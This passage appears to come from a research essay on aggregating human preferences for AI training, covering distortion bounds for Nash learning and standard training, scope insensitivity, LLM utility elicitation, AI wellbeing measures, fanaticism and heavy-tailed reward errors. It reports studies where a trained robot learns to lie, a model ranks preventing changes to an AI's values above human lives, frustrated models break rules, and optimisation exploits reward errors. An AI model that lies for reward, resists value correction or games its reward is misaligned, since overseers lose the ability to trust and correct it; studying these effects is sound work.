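Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much can be lost by ignoring the intensity of preferences. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and assume a Bradley-Terry model of choice, which multiplies differences in utility by b, a measure of how sharply choices follow utilities. With b = 5, a person chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. Like Zhao and colleagues, they measure the loss by the method's distortion, taking the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

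Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose about 2.5% of patients value one particular answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. With b = 5, a patient in the minority chooses that answer 99.3% of the time, which is 49.3 percentage points more often than chance. A patient in the majority chooses against it 51.25% of the time, only 1.25 points more often than chance. Each minority patient cares 100 times as much as each majority patient but affects the vote only about 39 times as much.

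At these numbers, every vote between two answers is a tie. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others have about 0.01, but the votes don't show which answer is special. If there are many answers, any method will almost always miss it and get about 2.5 times less utility than it could have. In general, if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

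(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. By construction, its policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that at b = 5, any policy that does this has at least 1/2.53 of the highest average utility.

They consider b = 4.6 a plausible value, since people would then choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. The distortion is then 2.34, so Nash learning gets at least 43% of the highest possible average utility.

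The bound rises with b, so the possible loss is larger when people choose more carefully, because their mistakes are the only evidence in the data of how strongly they prefer one answer to another. When b is close to 0, the probability of choosing an answer rises almost in proportion to its advantage, so counting votes is nearly the same as adding utilities, and the distortion is close to 1. If people never made mistakes, the worst-case loss would have no fixed limit and would grow with the number of answers. The guarantee therefore depends on the same assumption about noise as the view that choices reveal the scale, although Nash learning does not require an estimate of b.

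More comparisons per person can help, because one choice from each patient can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong preferences. If we ask each patient twice, indifferent patients will repeat their answer only half the time, while patients with a strong preference nearly always will. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, and developers could then optimise for fairness as well as for the average.

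### When standard training does much worse

Standard training has a weaker guarantee than Nash learning, but the guarantee is still tolerable if nothing limits how far the model can move from the reference model. Its distortion then equals that of the Borda rule. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that this is at most twice the unavoidable loss, or about 5.1 at b = 5.

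In practice, developers limit how far the model can move, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with b. The following example uses their construction with b = 5:

| | Full explanation | Evasive answer | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of patients | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3% of patients | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose nurses wrote most of the answers in the training data, and nearly all of those answers are full explanations. The robot's own model hardly ever writes a full explanation, and the limit on how much training can change it stops it from learning to, so it can only choose between evasive answers and lies.

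The evasive answer and the lie both usually lose to a full explanation, but the lie wins 3.6% of the time and the evasive answer 3.2%, because the small minority strongly prefers the lie. Almost all the comparisons are with full explanations, so the lie gets the higher reward and the robot learns to lie. The average utility is then 0.03, compared with 0.19 for evasive answers. In a similar example with b = 10, average utility falls by a factor of more than 300.

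Nash learning avoids this mistake because it uses patients' direct comparisons of the two answers the robot can give. Patients choose the evasive answer over the lie 71% of the time.

The example works only if the answers in the data differ greatly from the answers the model gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch. They prove that if the compared answers come from the reference model, a version of standard training that caps the rewards has a distortion within a constant factor of the best possible. Collecting comparisons of the model's own answers may therefore matter more than replacing standard training with Nash learning.

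### The common scale in the theorem

These results suggest that rankings are nearly enough, with a known and moderate loss, when everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. That condition already assumes a common scale. It is a weaker assumption than most in this field, because it lets some people care less than others, but it limits how much more anyone can care.

Suppose the minority in the tied example values its special answer at 10 instead of 1. Its members already choose that answer 99.3% of the time, so their votes barely change. The votes still tie if the minority is slightly smaller, but the loss rises from a factor of 2.5 to about 25. We can't tell from the rankings which case we are in.

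The theorem also uses the same b for everyone. If Ann chooses the truth over a lie 99% of the time and Ben does so 73% of the time, the theorem implies that Ann has more at stake, even though Ben may care just as much and be less attentive. The theorem therefore compares differences in utility between people, which Robbins thought impossible.

A ratio of average utilities also needs a zero point. Adding 1 to every utility in the tied example changes none of the choices, but it makes the special answer only 1.5% better than the others instead of 2.5 times as good.

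None of this affects how Nash learning works, since it uses no utilities. Someone who agrees with Robbins can still defend it for respecting majorities. But they can't cite the distortion theorem in its favour, or say that a trivial preference of 51% should sometimes give way to an intense preference of 49%.

### The sign estimator

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) instead accept average utility as the right goal and ask when choices reveal which answer has the higher average utility.

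Their answer requires people's utilities to be symmetric around the average, so that for everyone who values a response more than average, someone else values it less by the same amount. Suppose the gain from hearing the truth instead of an evasive response is −3, 1 or 5 for equal numbers of patients. These gains are symmetric around their average of 1. With b = 1, the three groups choose the truth 5%, 73% and 99% of the time, or 59% overall. When utilities are symmetric, a response that is chosen over another more than half the time always has the higher average utility.

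The sign estimator therefore selects rewards that rank the two answers correctly in as many comparisons as possible. It ignores the size of the differences in reward, whereas standard training also fits the rewards to how often each answer wins. Developers can switch to the sign estimator by replacing one formula in an ordinary training program.

The change matters because standard training gives less weight to people with strong preferences. Aouad and colleagues prove that, for data that follow a bell curve, standard training learns a weighted average of people's values. The weight depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person chooses one answer over the other. This product is 0.25 for someone undecided and about 0.01 for someone who chooses the same answer 99% of the time.

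Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over another, for 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted utilities to these probabilities and treated the average as the truth. They then measured the angle between the true and learned values, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. Standard training was off by 63° and the sign estimator by 41°. The sign estimator also reduced disagreement about which answer was better from about 12% to 8%.

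The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method seems to work despite some departure from it. But it fails when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people slightly prefer an option, gaining 1 each, and 30% strongly oppose it. If each opponent would lose 10, the average effect is −2.3, yet the option wins 51% of the votes. They use the example to criticise standard training, but the sign estimator would choose that option too. Moral questions often involve minorities with a great deal at stake, whose interests are the most likely to be lost in a ranking.

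In their experiment, Aouad and colleagues also assume a common unit for preference strength. They give everyone's choices the same amount of noise, so a simulated person counts as having stronger preferences if GPT-4o-mini gave more extreme probabilities for that person.

In general, the sign estimator recovers only the order of the average utilities. It can also recover their magnitudes, up to an overall unit, if the utility of an answer is a weighted sum of known features and the comparisons are varied enough. If honesty and safety were two such features, comparisons that trade one against the other in many different amounts would determine their relative weight. The scale then comes from the assumption that values add up, as it does when one measures everything in boxes. Without that assumption, developers can use the estimator to find the best answer to each prompt, but not to decide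 whether a better medical answer is worth a worse recipe. That choice underlies Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem for a single developer.

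## Whether people and language models hold stable magnitudes

Asking people for prices makes sense only if they have some idea of how much things matter. Fitting utilities to choices recovers a magnitude only if there is one behind the choices. A stable magnitude should grow with the amount at stake and stay roughly the same when someone asks about it differently. Economists and psychologists have tested people for both properties for decades, and researchers have recently started testing language models too.

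### Paying to save birds

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay to put nets over waste-oil ponds where migrating waterfowl were dying. Some people read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88.

The first group's offers work out to about 4 cents a bird, and the third group's to 0.04 cents. A reward model trained on the first group's prices would assign each bird about 90 times the value that a model trained on the third group's prices would. Most people could have added more than $8 for the largest number of birds, although limited budgets explain why nobody offered $8,000.

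When people are asked how much they would pay to save birds from oil, the number of birds hardly affects the sum they state. Economists call this scope insensitivity. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, suggest that people picture a single bird soaked in oil, whatever the number, and state a sum that expresses how they feel about it.

Hanemann (1994) criticises the bird study in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation*. He points out that the interviewers stopped people in shopping centres, and that the questionnaire also described the numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which sound much more alike than 2,000 and 200,000. Carson (1997) reviewed other studies of this kind in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* and found that in most of them, people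 offered significantly more for larger benefits.

But a significant increase can still be far too small. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) therefore used a stricter test in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*. They asked some people to value a whole programme of improvements and others to value one part of it, assuming the earlier parts were already in place. The values of the parts should add up to roughly the value of the whole, but their sum was about three times as large.

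Attempts to make people more sensitive to the number of people they would help have had limited success. One technique is to ask what someone would give to help one child before asking what they would give to help a group. Maier, Caviola and colleagues tried raising the number in several steps in *Investigating (Sequential) Unit Asking* (2023). Donations for the whole group were no higher than with the simpler technique, and people remained very insensitive to number.

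These results make it hard to infer exchange rates from prices, but they don't prove that people have no magnitudes in mind. Money may be a poor way to express them. Someone who sees 2,000 and 200,000 birds side by side will surely say that the second matters more, and may be able to say roughly how much more. But annotators normally see one case at a time, which is a problem for developers. If one nurse prices a single lie and another prices a hundred, the two answers may be almost the same.

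### Relabelling happiness

Ratings avoid money but have a different problem, which Bond and Lang (2019) describe in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. Surveys often ask people whether they are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". Researchers score the answers 1, 2 and 3 and compare averages, but the answers themselves only have an order. Suppose two groups answer as follows:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with scores 1, 2, 3 | Average with scores 1, 2, 5 |
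|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Group B | 25% | 45% | 30% | 2.05 | 2.65 |

Group A is happier under the usual scores, but group B is happier if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is three times as large as the step below it. Both sets of scores fit the answers equally well.

Bond and Lang show that the problem remains even if researchers estimate the happiness behind the answers. The usual statistical models assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Replacing every level of happiness h with e^(ch), for some positive number c, keeps everyone in the same order, but the average becomes

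average of e^(ch) = exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

The average now depends on the spread as well as the mean. Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while group B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. With c = 1, the new averages are 4.48 for A and 4.57 for B, so the order reverses. This relabelling stretches the top of the scale, and a similar one stretches the bottom. Unless the groups have exactly the same spread, one of these relabellings can always reverse the order. Bond and Lang use them to reverse well-known findings about happiness, including those about income, marriage and unemployment.

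One reply is to compare medians, as *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2022) does. Relabelling the scale cannot change which group has the higher median, as long as it keeps people in the same order. This keeps many comparisons between groups valid but discards information about magnitudes, because the median stays the same however miserable the least happy people are.

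In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) use response times to learn about how happiness varies among people who give the same survey answer. They reason that people respond more slowly the closer they are to the border between two answers. In their online survey, the data contradicted the usual assumptions in some cases but broadly supported the conclusions that researchers normally draw.

Another reply is that happiness ratings predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, found that people who rate their job, relationship or home lower are more likely to leave it later, and that each step down the scale adds about the same amount to the chance of leaving. The steps are therefore roughly equal in their effect on behaviour, though they could still be unequal in how they feel.

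Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) ask in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* how uneven the steps would have to be before a published result changed sign. In the table above, group B overtakes group A once the upper step is more than 1.5 times the lower one, so that result is fragile. A result that reversed only if one step were fifty times another would be much safer. This seems the most useful reply for AI developers, because they could run the same check on annotators' ratings. But the check can't show how large the steps are, so calculating an exchange rate from the ratings would still require assuming their size.

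### Exchange rates between lives in GPT-4o

Developers now often use language models in place of human graders, so it also matters whether the models' choices contain magnitudes. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They fitted utilities to the answers with a version of Thurstone's random choice model.

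The larger models had highly consistent preferences. The chance of finding a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% for the largest. The utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fit, with better accuracy for larger models.

Cycles and predictions mostly test the order of the utilities. A better test of magnitude is whether the utility of a gamble equals the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. The gap between the two was smaller in larger models. This is good evidence that the utilities capture more than a ranking, since there would be no reason to expect a ranking alone to predict how models value gambles.

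To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same thing and fitted a curve for each:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

On this curve, every tenfold increase adds the same utility, so going from 10 lives to 100 counts for as much as going from 1 to 10. The exchange rate between lives in two countries is the ratio of numbers at which the two curves give the same utility. If both countries have the same slope a, the rate is

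lives in country X per life in country Y = exp((b of Y − b of X) / a)

The researchers found that GPT-4o's choices gave about 10 lives in the United States the same weight as one in Japan, and about 10 Christian lives the same weight as one atheist life. The choices also gave the model's own wellbeing more weight than that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing some nationalities above others.

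The formula divides by a, so a model that responds weakly to numbers will appear to have extreme exchange rates. If a is 0.5 and the two countries differ by 1.15 in b, the rate is 10 to 1. If a is 0.25, the same difference gives 100 to 1. The formula would also give extreme rates for the people in the bird study, whose offers rose by $8 for a hundredfold increase in birds. If they would pay $10 more for ducks than for the same number of geese, the rate would be over 300 geese to one duck. The 10-to-1 rate may therefore reflect a moderate preference between countries combined with a weak response to number.

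The question's wording allows another explanation, because it calls the two options "observations about the state of the world" and asks which "implied state" the model prefers. A model could treat news of lives saved in a country as a clue about what else is happening there, and its choice would then depend on more than the lives.

In Mazeika and colleagues' comparisons, models sometimes chose by position, always picking the first option or always the second. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in close cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, which turns this pattern into a 50% preference. The utilities then fitted much better, so the pattern probably reflects something like indifference. But a model that couldn't rank the two options might answer in the same way, and the method would still give those options nearly equal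 utilities.

### How the writing task changes the exchange rate

The utilities in *Utility Engineering* barely changed when the researchers translated or reworded the questions, added typing errors, or put the questions after long stretches of unrelated code. None of these changes altered the model's task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task by asking models to make their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question.

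Two experiments, one on preferences between countries and one on utilities, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. The utility experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven regions, sums of money, animals saved and changes to an AI's own future. Each model compared every pair of outcomes 20 times in each context, 10 times with each outcome listed first.

The broad order hardly changed. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Finer differences were less stable, and 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Animals and human lives moved most, while world events such as nuclear war moved least.

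To study magnitudes, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's to get an exchange rate. If preventing a death has twice the utility of receiving $1 million in one context and five times in another, the exchange rate has shifted 2.5-fold. The table gives the shift between the lowest and highest rates across the five contexts for the median pair of outcomes.

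| Model | Median shift in exchange rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68-fold |
| Average | 2.47-fold |

The smallest model was the most stable and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least. Larger models give more coherent answers within one context, but these results give no sign that they are more consistent between contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

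The 2.47-fold figure probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because taking the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates exaggerates the difference. The typical shift between two contexts was 1.55-fold. Ratios become very unstable when the outcome in the denominator is close to "no change", which may help explain why one pair in ten shifted more than 22-fold. These ratios of utilities also differ from the numbers of lives in *Utility Engineering*, so the result doesn't directly show how far GPT-4o's 10-to-1 rate would move.

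Noise is unlikely to explain all of the variation in the models' choices. In the experiment on countries, changing the context significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording and 5% for changing the randomness of its answers. Trhlik and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models have one set of values and are guessing what someone would write in a Reddit post or a news article. The reason hardly matters to a developer who uses a model's choices as training data, because the exchange rate in the data will depend on the context either way.

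### Whether the utilities motivate anything

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of choices left out of the fit. When the options differed only in how many members of a given religion, nationality or species were saved, utility almost always rose with the number saved (mean rank correlation 0.9998).

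A rank correlation shows only that larger numbers tend to score higher, so this result differs less from the bird study than it appears to. The fitted scores suggest that the number saved matters rather little. For Kimi K2.5, saving 60 humans scores 2.36, saving two humans 1.82 and saving one cockroach −2.29. Going from two people to 60 adds 0.54, while going from a cockroach to two people adds 4.11. On a log curve through the two human scores, an error of 0.1 in utility would nearly double the number of people in an exchange rate. The magnitudes can therefore be too imprecise for trade-offs between large numbers even when the order is almost perfect.

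The main experiment tested whether the utilities also work as incentives. A model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, after reading that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models then compared the two texts without knowing which was which. The same procedure tested several other changes to the prompt:

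| First version of the prompt | Second version | First version wins, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a great effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" at the task | "You are skilled" at it | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

High-utility outcomes did not reliably improve the models' writing, and larger gaps in utility didn't help. The models wrote no better for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than for a competition with nothing at stake. They could have written better, since appeals for effort improved their writing in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

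So a high utility for an outcome doesn't mean that a model will work harder to bring it about. This is reassuring for anyone worried that the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* are hidden goals, but it is weaker evidence against using the utilities to predict decisions. A model might not believe in the sponsor, or might have learned to write equally well whatever the reward. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost. They also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

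### A zero point for models

The utilities fitted so far have no natural zero. Zhou and Ackerman set the average utility to zero, so saving one person can get a negative score only because most other options save more. Trhlik and colleagues set zero at "no change", which is more meaningful but still a choice of baseline.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) makes the stronger claim that models have a zero point separating good experiences from bad ones. The paper studies "functional wellbeing", meaning behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being that can feel. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an unsigned guide to the paper, explains that the researchers asked models to choose between pairs of experiences, such as helping write a medical school acceptance letter and helping fake an insurance claim. They then fitted a utility to the choices.

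As with reward models, comparisons like these can't establish a zero point without further evidence about which experiences a model treats as worse than nothing. The paper identifies a threshold below which models consistently treat experiences as negative, and compares the scores with the models' behaviour. Models with a tool for ending a conversation used it significantly more often in conversations with very negative scores, and this effect was stronger in larger models.

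For Gemini 3.1 Pro, hearing a user's good news scores 2.30, coding 0.70, tedious tasks −0.33 and attempts to make the model break its rules −1.63. Many ordinary tasks score close to zero, including legal work (0.13), nonsensical input (−0.04) and writing bad news (−0.12). Lowering the zero point by 0.15, less than 4% of the range of scores, would make the last two positive. The Center for AI Safety also ranks models by the share of their experiences that are not confidently negative, so moving the zero point could affect those rankings too.

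The estimate can help predict when a model will try to leave a conversation, but it is much harder to say that the model leaves because the conversation is bad for it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model could end a conversation because of that training alone. The training might also explain why an attempt to make Gemini 3.1 Pro break its rules scores lower than talking to a user in crisis (−1.34).

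In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), Berg and Kaiser tried to separate a model's internal state from such learned responses to words. They first measured the difference between a model's internal activity on happy and unhappy passages. They then added some of this difference to the model's activity while it processed text about one of two meaningless "zones", switched it off, and asked the model which zone it would rather continue in. The text was identical in every condition. In five of seven models, the choice shifted towards the zone with the more positive activity, and larger additions shifted it further.

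This is some of the best evidence that a model can hold a magnitude that affects its choices. But the effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, so the model seems to treat the zone as good or bad rather than remember how it felt there. A further test used only OLMo-2-32B, which often removed a negative state when it could but didn't tend to give itself a positive one. Its removal of negative states fits the idea of a zero point, with states below it that the model acts to escape. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether the model feels anything.

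Other researchers are less sure that there is a single state to measure. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), different measures of welfare agreed in some models and conditions but changed with the wording, and the researchers were unsure whether they had measured welfare. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether several measures agree and whether they predict behaviour in new settings. In their preliminary tests on Gemma 3 27B, repeatedly rejecting the model's answers increased several signs of frustration and made the model more likely to break rules. They treat this as a safety problem whether or not the model has moral status.

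Even a perfectly stable zero point would not show that a model's experiences matter morally. That depends on whether the experiences are conscious, or on whatever else gives a being moral status. The *AI Wellbeing* paper takes no position on whether models deserve moral concern. The scores are also a poor guide to how much other things matter. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #72*, a newsletter about the research, models preferred text about cozy afternoons to curing cancer.

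A zero also doesn't provide a unit that models share with people. We can't work out from a score of −1.63 how many such conversations would be as bad as one human headache. Adding scores requires more than a zero and a shared unit. Nebel (2023) argues in *The Sum of Well-Being* that we can sum wellbeing only if there is some natural way of combining the things that have it, as there is for lengths. A model can have two conversations in a row, but the second isn't necessarily as bad for it as the first, and two copies of a model having one conversation each aren't necessarily twice as badly off as one.

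## How the range of a scale matters under strong optimisation

Even if people hold stable magnitudes, annotators can report them only for the kinds of cases they see. Judgements about helping up to 100 people contain no direct information about helping a million, yet a capable system may find ways to do that. The system's learned objective then has to extrapolate, and the result depends on the shape of the scale and on whether it has an upper limit.

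### Two scales that agree on the data

Suppose two teams of developers fit different scales to the same judgements about the number of people helped, n:

first scale: u = n

second scale: u = 1000(1 − e^(−n/1000))

The second curve is nearly straight at first, then flattens out and never rises above 1,000. For 100 people, the first scale gives a score of 100 and the second gives 95. Asking annotators about gambles would hardly separate the two scales either. Helping 50 people for certain is as good as a 50% chance of helping 100 on the first scale and a 51.25% chance on the second, and few annotators could tell those chances apart.

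Now suppose a system can either help 500 people for certain or take a 1% chance of helping a million.

| | 500 for certain | 1% chance of a million | Chance of a million that is as good as 500 for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 500 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Second scale | 393 | 10 | 39% |

A system using the first scale takes the gamble, and a system using the second refuses it. The chances in the last column differ by a factor of nearly 800.

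Both scales rank helping more people above helping fewer, so the difference between them matters only when there is risk or a competing value. Suppose a lie subtracts 50 points. On either scale, the system should tell one lie to help 100 people instead of none. But helping 4,000 people instead of 3,000 adds 1,000 points on the first scale and only 31 on the second, so the system should lie under the first scale but not under the second.

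A system that can never help more than 100 people stays within the range where the scales nearly agree. Making it more capable takes it into the range where they disagree, even though its objective hasn't changed.

### When the loss stays limited

If errors of scale stay small, the loss they cause can be bounded. Suppose all values are positive, and the learned value of every option is between half and twice its true value. The best option's learned value is then at least half its true value, and the option the system picks has a learned value at least as high. The true value of the system's pick is at least half its learned value, so the system gets at least a quarter of what was possible, however many options it searches.

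The guarantee holds only if the error is limited for every option, including those far from the data. The two scales above are within 5% of each other up to 100 people, but at a million people they differ by a factor of 1,000.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study weaker conditions. They call a learned objective catastrophic if optimising it ever harder always drives human value towards its lowest possible level. In their first model, the world has a finite number of states. People and the system each score every state from 0 to 1, and training ensures that their scores differ in only a small share of states. Unless people give some state a score of 1, a single wrong score is enough for a catastrophic objective to exist.

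One example is a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn. People score the four combinations 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The system has the same scores, except that it gives the crash 1. Suppose it chooses each combination with a probability proportional to e^(k × score), where k measures how hard it optimises. At k = 0 it chooses at random, and the average human score is 0.5. The average falls to 0.26 at k = 10 and to 0.006 at k = 50.

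In the second model, the world is continuous, and training makes large disagreements as rare as the developers like. A catastrophic objective still always exists, because its scores can have a very thin spike at the worst state.

In the third model, the system values everything people value and always prefers more of each good, but it may trade one good for another at the wrong exchange rate. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that increase with both would still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. In general, if the possible outcomes are bounded, then for each outcome in which no good can increase without another decreasing, some objective of this kind leads to that outcome. Human value can therefore fall as low as the worst of these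 outcomes, though reaching the very worst possible outcome requires an unusual set of options.

These theorems show that bad objectives can pass the tests, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that their spike is not particularly natural. The theorems also describe what happens as optimisation increases without limit, and they allow exchange rates to be wrong by any amount. But they apply to bounded values, so capping a scale does not by itself prevent the failure.

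### Should tiny chances of vast value decide?

If the first scale is correct, a one-in-a-trillion chance of helping enough people is better than helping 500 for certain. Philosophers also call this fanaticism, although here a tiny probability of an outcome determines the choice, rather than a tiny credence in a theory.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who could either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Expected value favours the research even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A large enough finite number of lives gives the same result.

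Many people find this absurd. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, takes the milder view that someone may reasonably choose the long shot but isn't required to. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

A series of attractive trades also supports fanaticism. Suppose you start out certain to help some people, and would always multiply your chance of success by 0.99 in return for helping ten times as many. After 1,000 trades, your chance is about 1 in 23,000, and after 10,000 it is less than 1 in 10⁴³. If each trade is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final long shot is better than the certainty you started with.

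To avoid this conclusion while keeping transitivity, one must refuse a trade somewhere. The second scale leads to such refusals. It gives 993 points to helping 5,000 people for certain and 990 to a 99% chance of helping a million, so a system using it would pass up the chance to help 200 times as many people in order to avoid a 1% risk of failure.

Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism also have to let their choices depend on remote events that they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. For example, if the scale counts everyone who has ever been helped by anybody, then whether the robot should lie to help 1,000 more people depends on how many people were helped thousands of years ago. Developers could count only the people the system itself helps, but they would still have to decide whether to restart the count with each decision or each year.

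*On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson, 2024) opposes Wilkinson's argument, and Cross and colleagues describe the paper as a direct rebuttal. One possible reply to Wilkinson is that the amount of risk it is reasonable to take may depend on the stakes, so a rule for small stakes need not extend to vast ones. That would justify refusing some of the trades in the series, but it would not show which trade to refuse first.

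Unbounded scales also cause a technical problem because they allow infinite expected values. In the St Petersburg gamble, a prize starts at 2 and doubles each time a coin lands heads, until the first tails. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected value is infinite. A 50% chance of playing therefore has the same expected value as playing for certain. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes that many decision theorists require utilities to be bounded for this reason. One drawback is that the value of an extra happy life must then depend on how many others there are. The paper instead proposes assigning different infinite values to such gambles, though this violates the continuity axiom.

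Even if fanaticism is true, developers have a practical reason to be cautious about it in a learned objective. A fanatical system's decisions depend on its most extreme values and smallest probabilities, the numbers developers are least able to check.

### Value across many orders of magnitude

A cap on the scale would sacrifice a great deal of value if moral value spans many orders of magnitude. In one version of this idea, value follows a power law, so a few of the things people like are vastly more valuable than all the rest. For instance, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would be enough for about 430 rats or a few hundred million nematode worms. People disagree about which of these would be best, but one might be far better than the others. Future technology could widen the range further by allowing minds that produce happiness much more efficiently than brains do.

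If this is right, a future that follows ordinary human preferences might achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value, perhaps as little as 1 part in 10²⁰. Nearly all of that loss would be invisible on the second scale, because its values barely change beyond a few thousand people.

The idea is speculative. Value might have diminishing returns, or people might have no determinate preferences about such strange outcomes, in which case there is no correct magnitude for a system to learn at that end of the scale. Even if the power law holds, trade could reduce the loss. People who value nature might take the few star systems with habitable planets, and people who want as much happiness as possible might take the many others, so each group would get most of what it values. Collecting more ratings of ordinary chatbot answers can't settle the matter, because those answers cover only a small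 part of the range.

### Heavy-tailed errors in reward

Extreme scores can also come from errors in the learned reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether the usual KL penalty for moving away from a reference model protects against such errors. They treated the learned reward as the true value plus an error. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

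Suppose the reference model's reward has a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability 1/t³. Training could raise that probability to 10/t, adding at least about 10 to the average reward. The table compares the KL divergence this requires with the KL divergence required for a light tail, where the original probability is e^(−t).

| Size of the extreme reward, t | Heavy tail, KL | Light tail, KL | Heavy tail, Rényi |
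|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

With a heavy tail, the more extreme the rewards a model pursues, the less it has to move from the reference model for the same gain in average reward, and the distance needed approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can therefore get an arbitrarily high reward while barely moving from the reference model and doing no more good than the reference model does. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference model leads to ever higher true value.

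Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the highest-scoring text it found 1% of the time would have added about 13 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 to the reward. But other researchers had already found that optimising a reward model too hard makes true performance fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those cases were not independent of true value, so light tails are not enough for safety.

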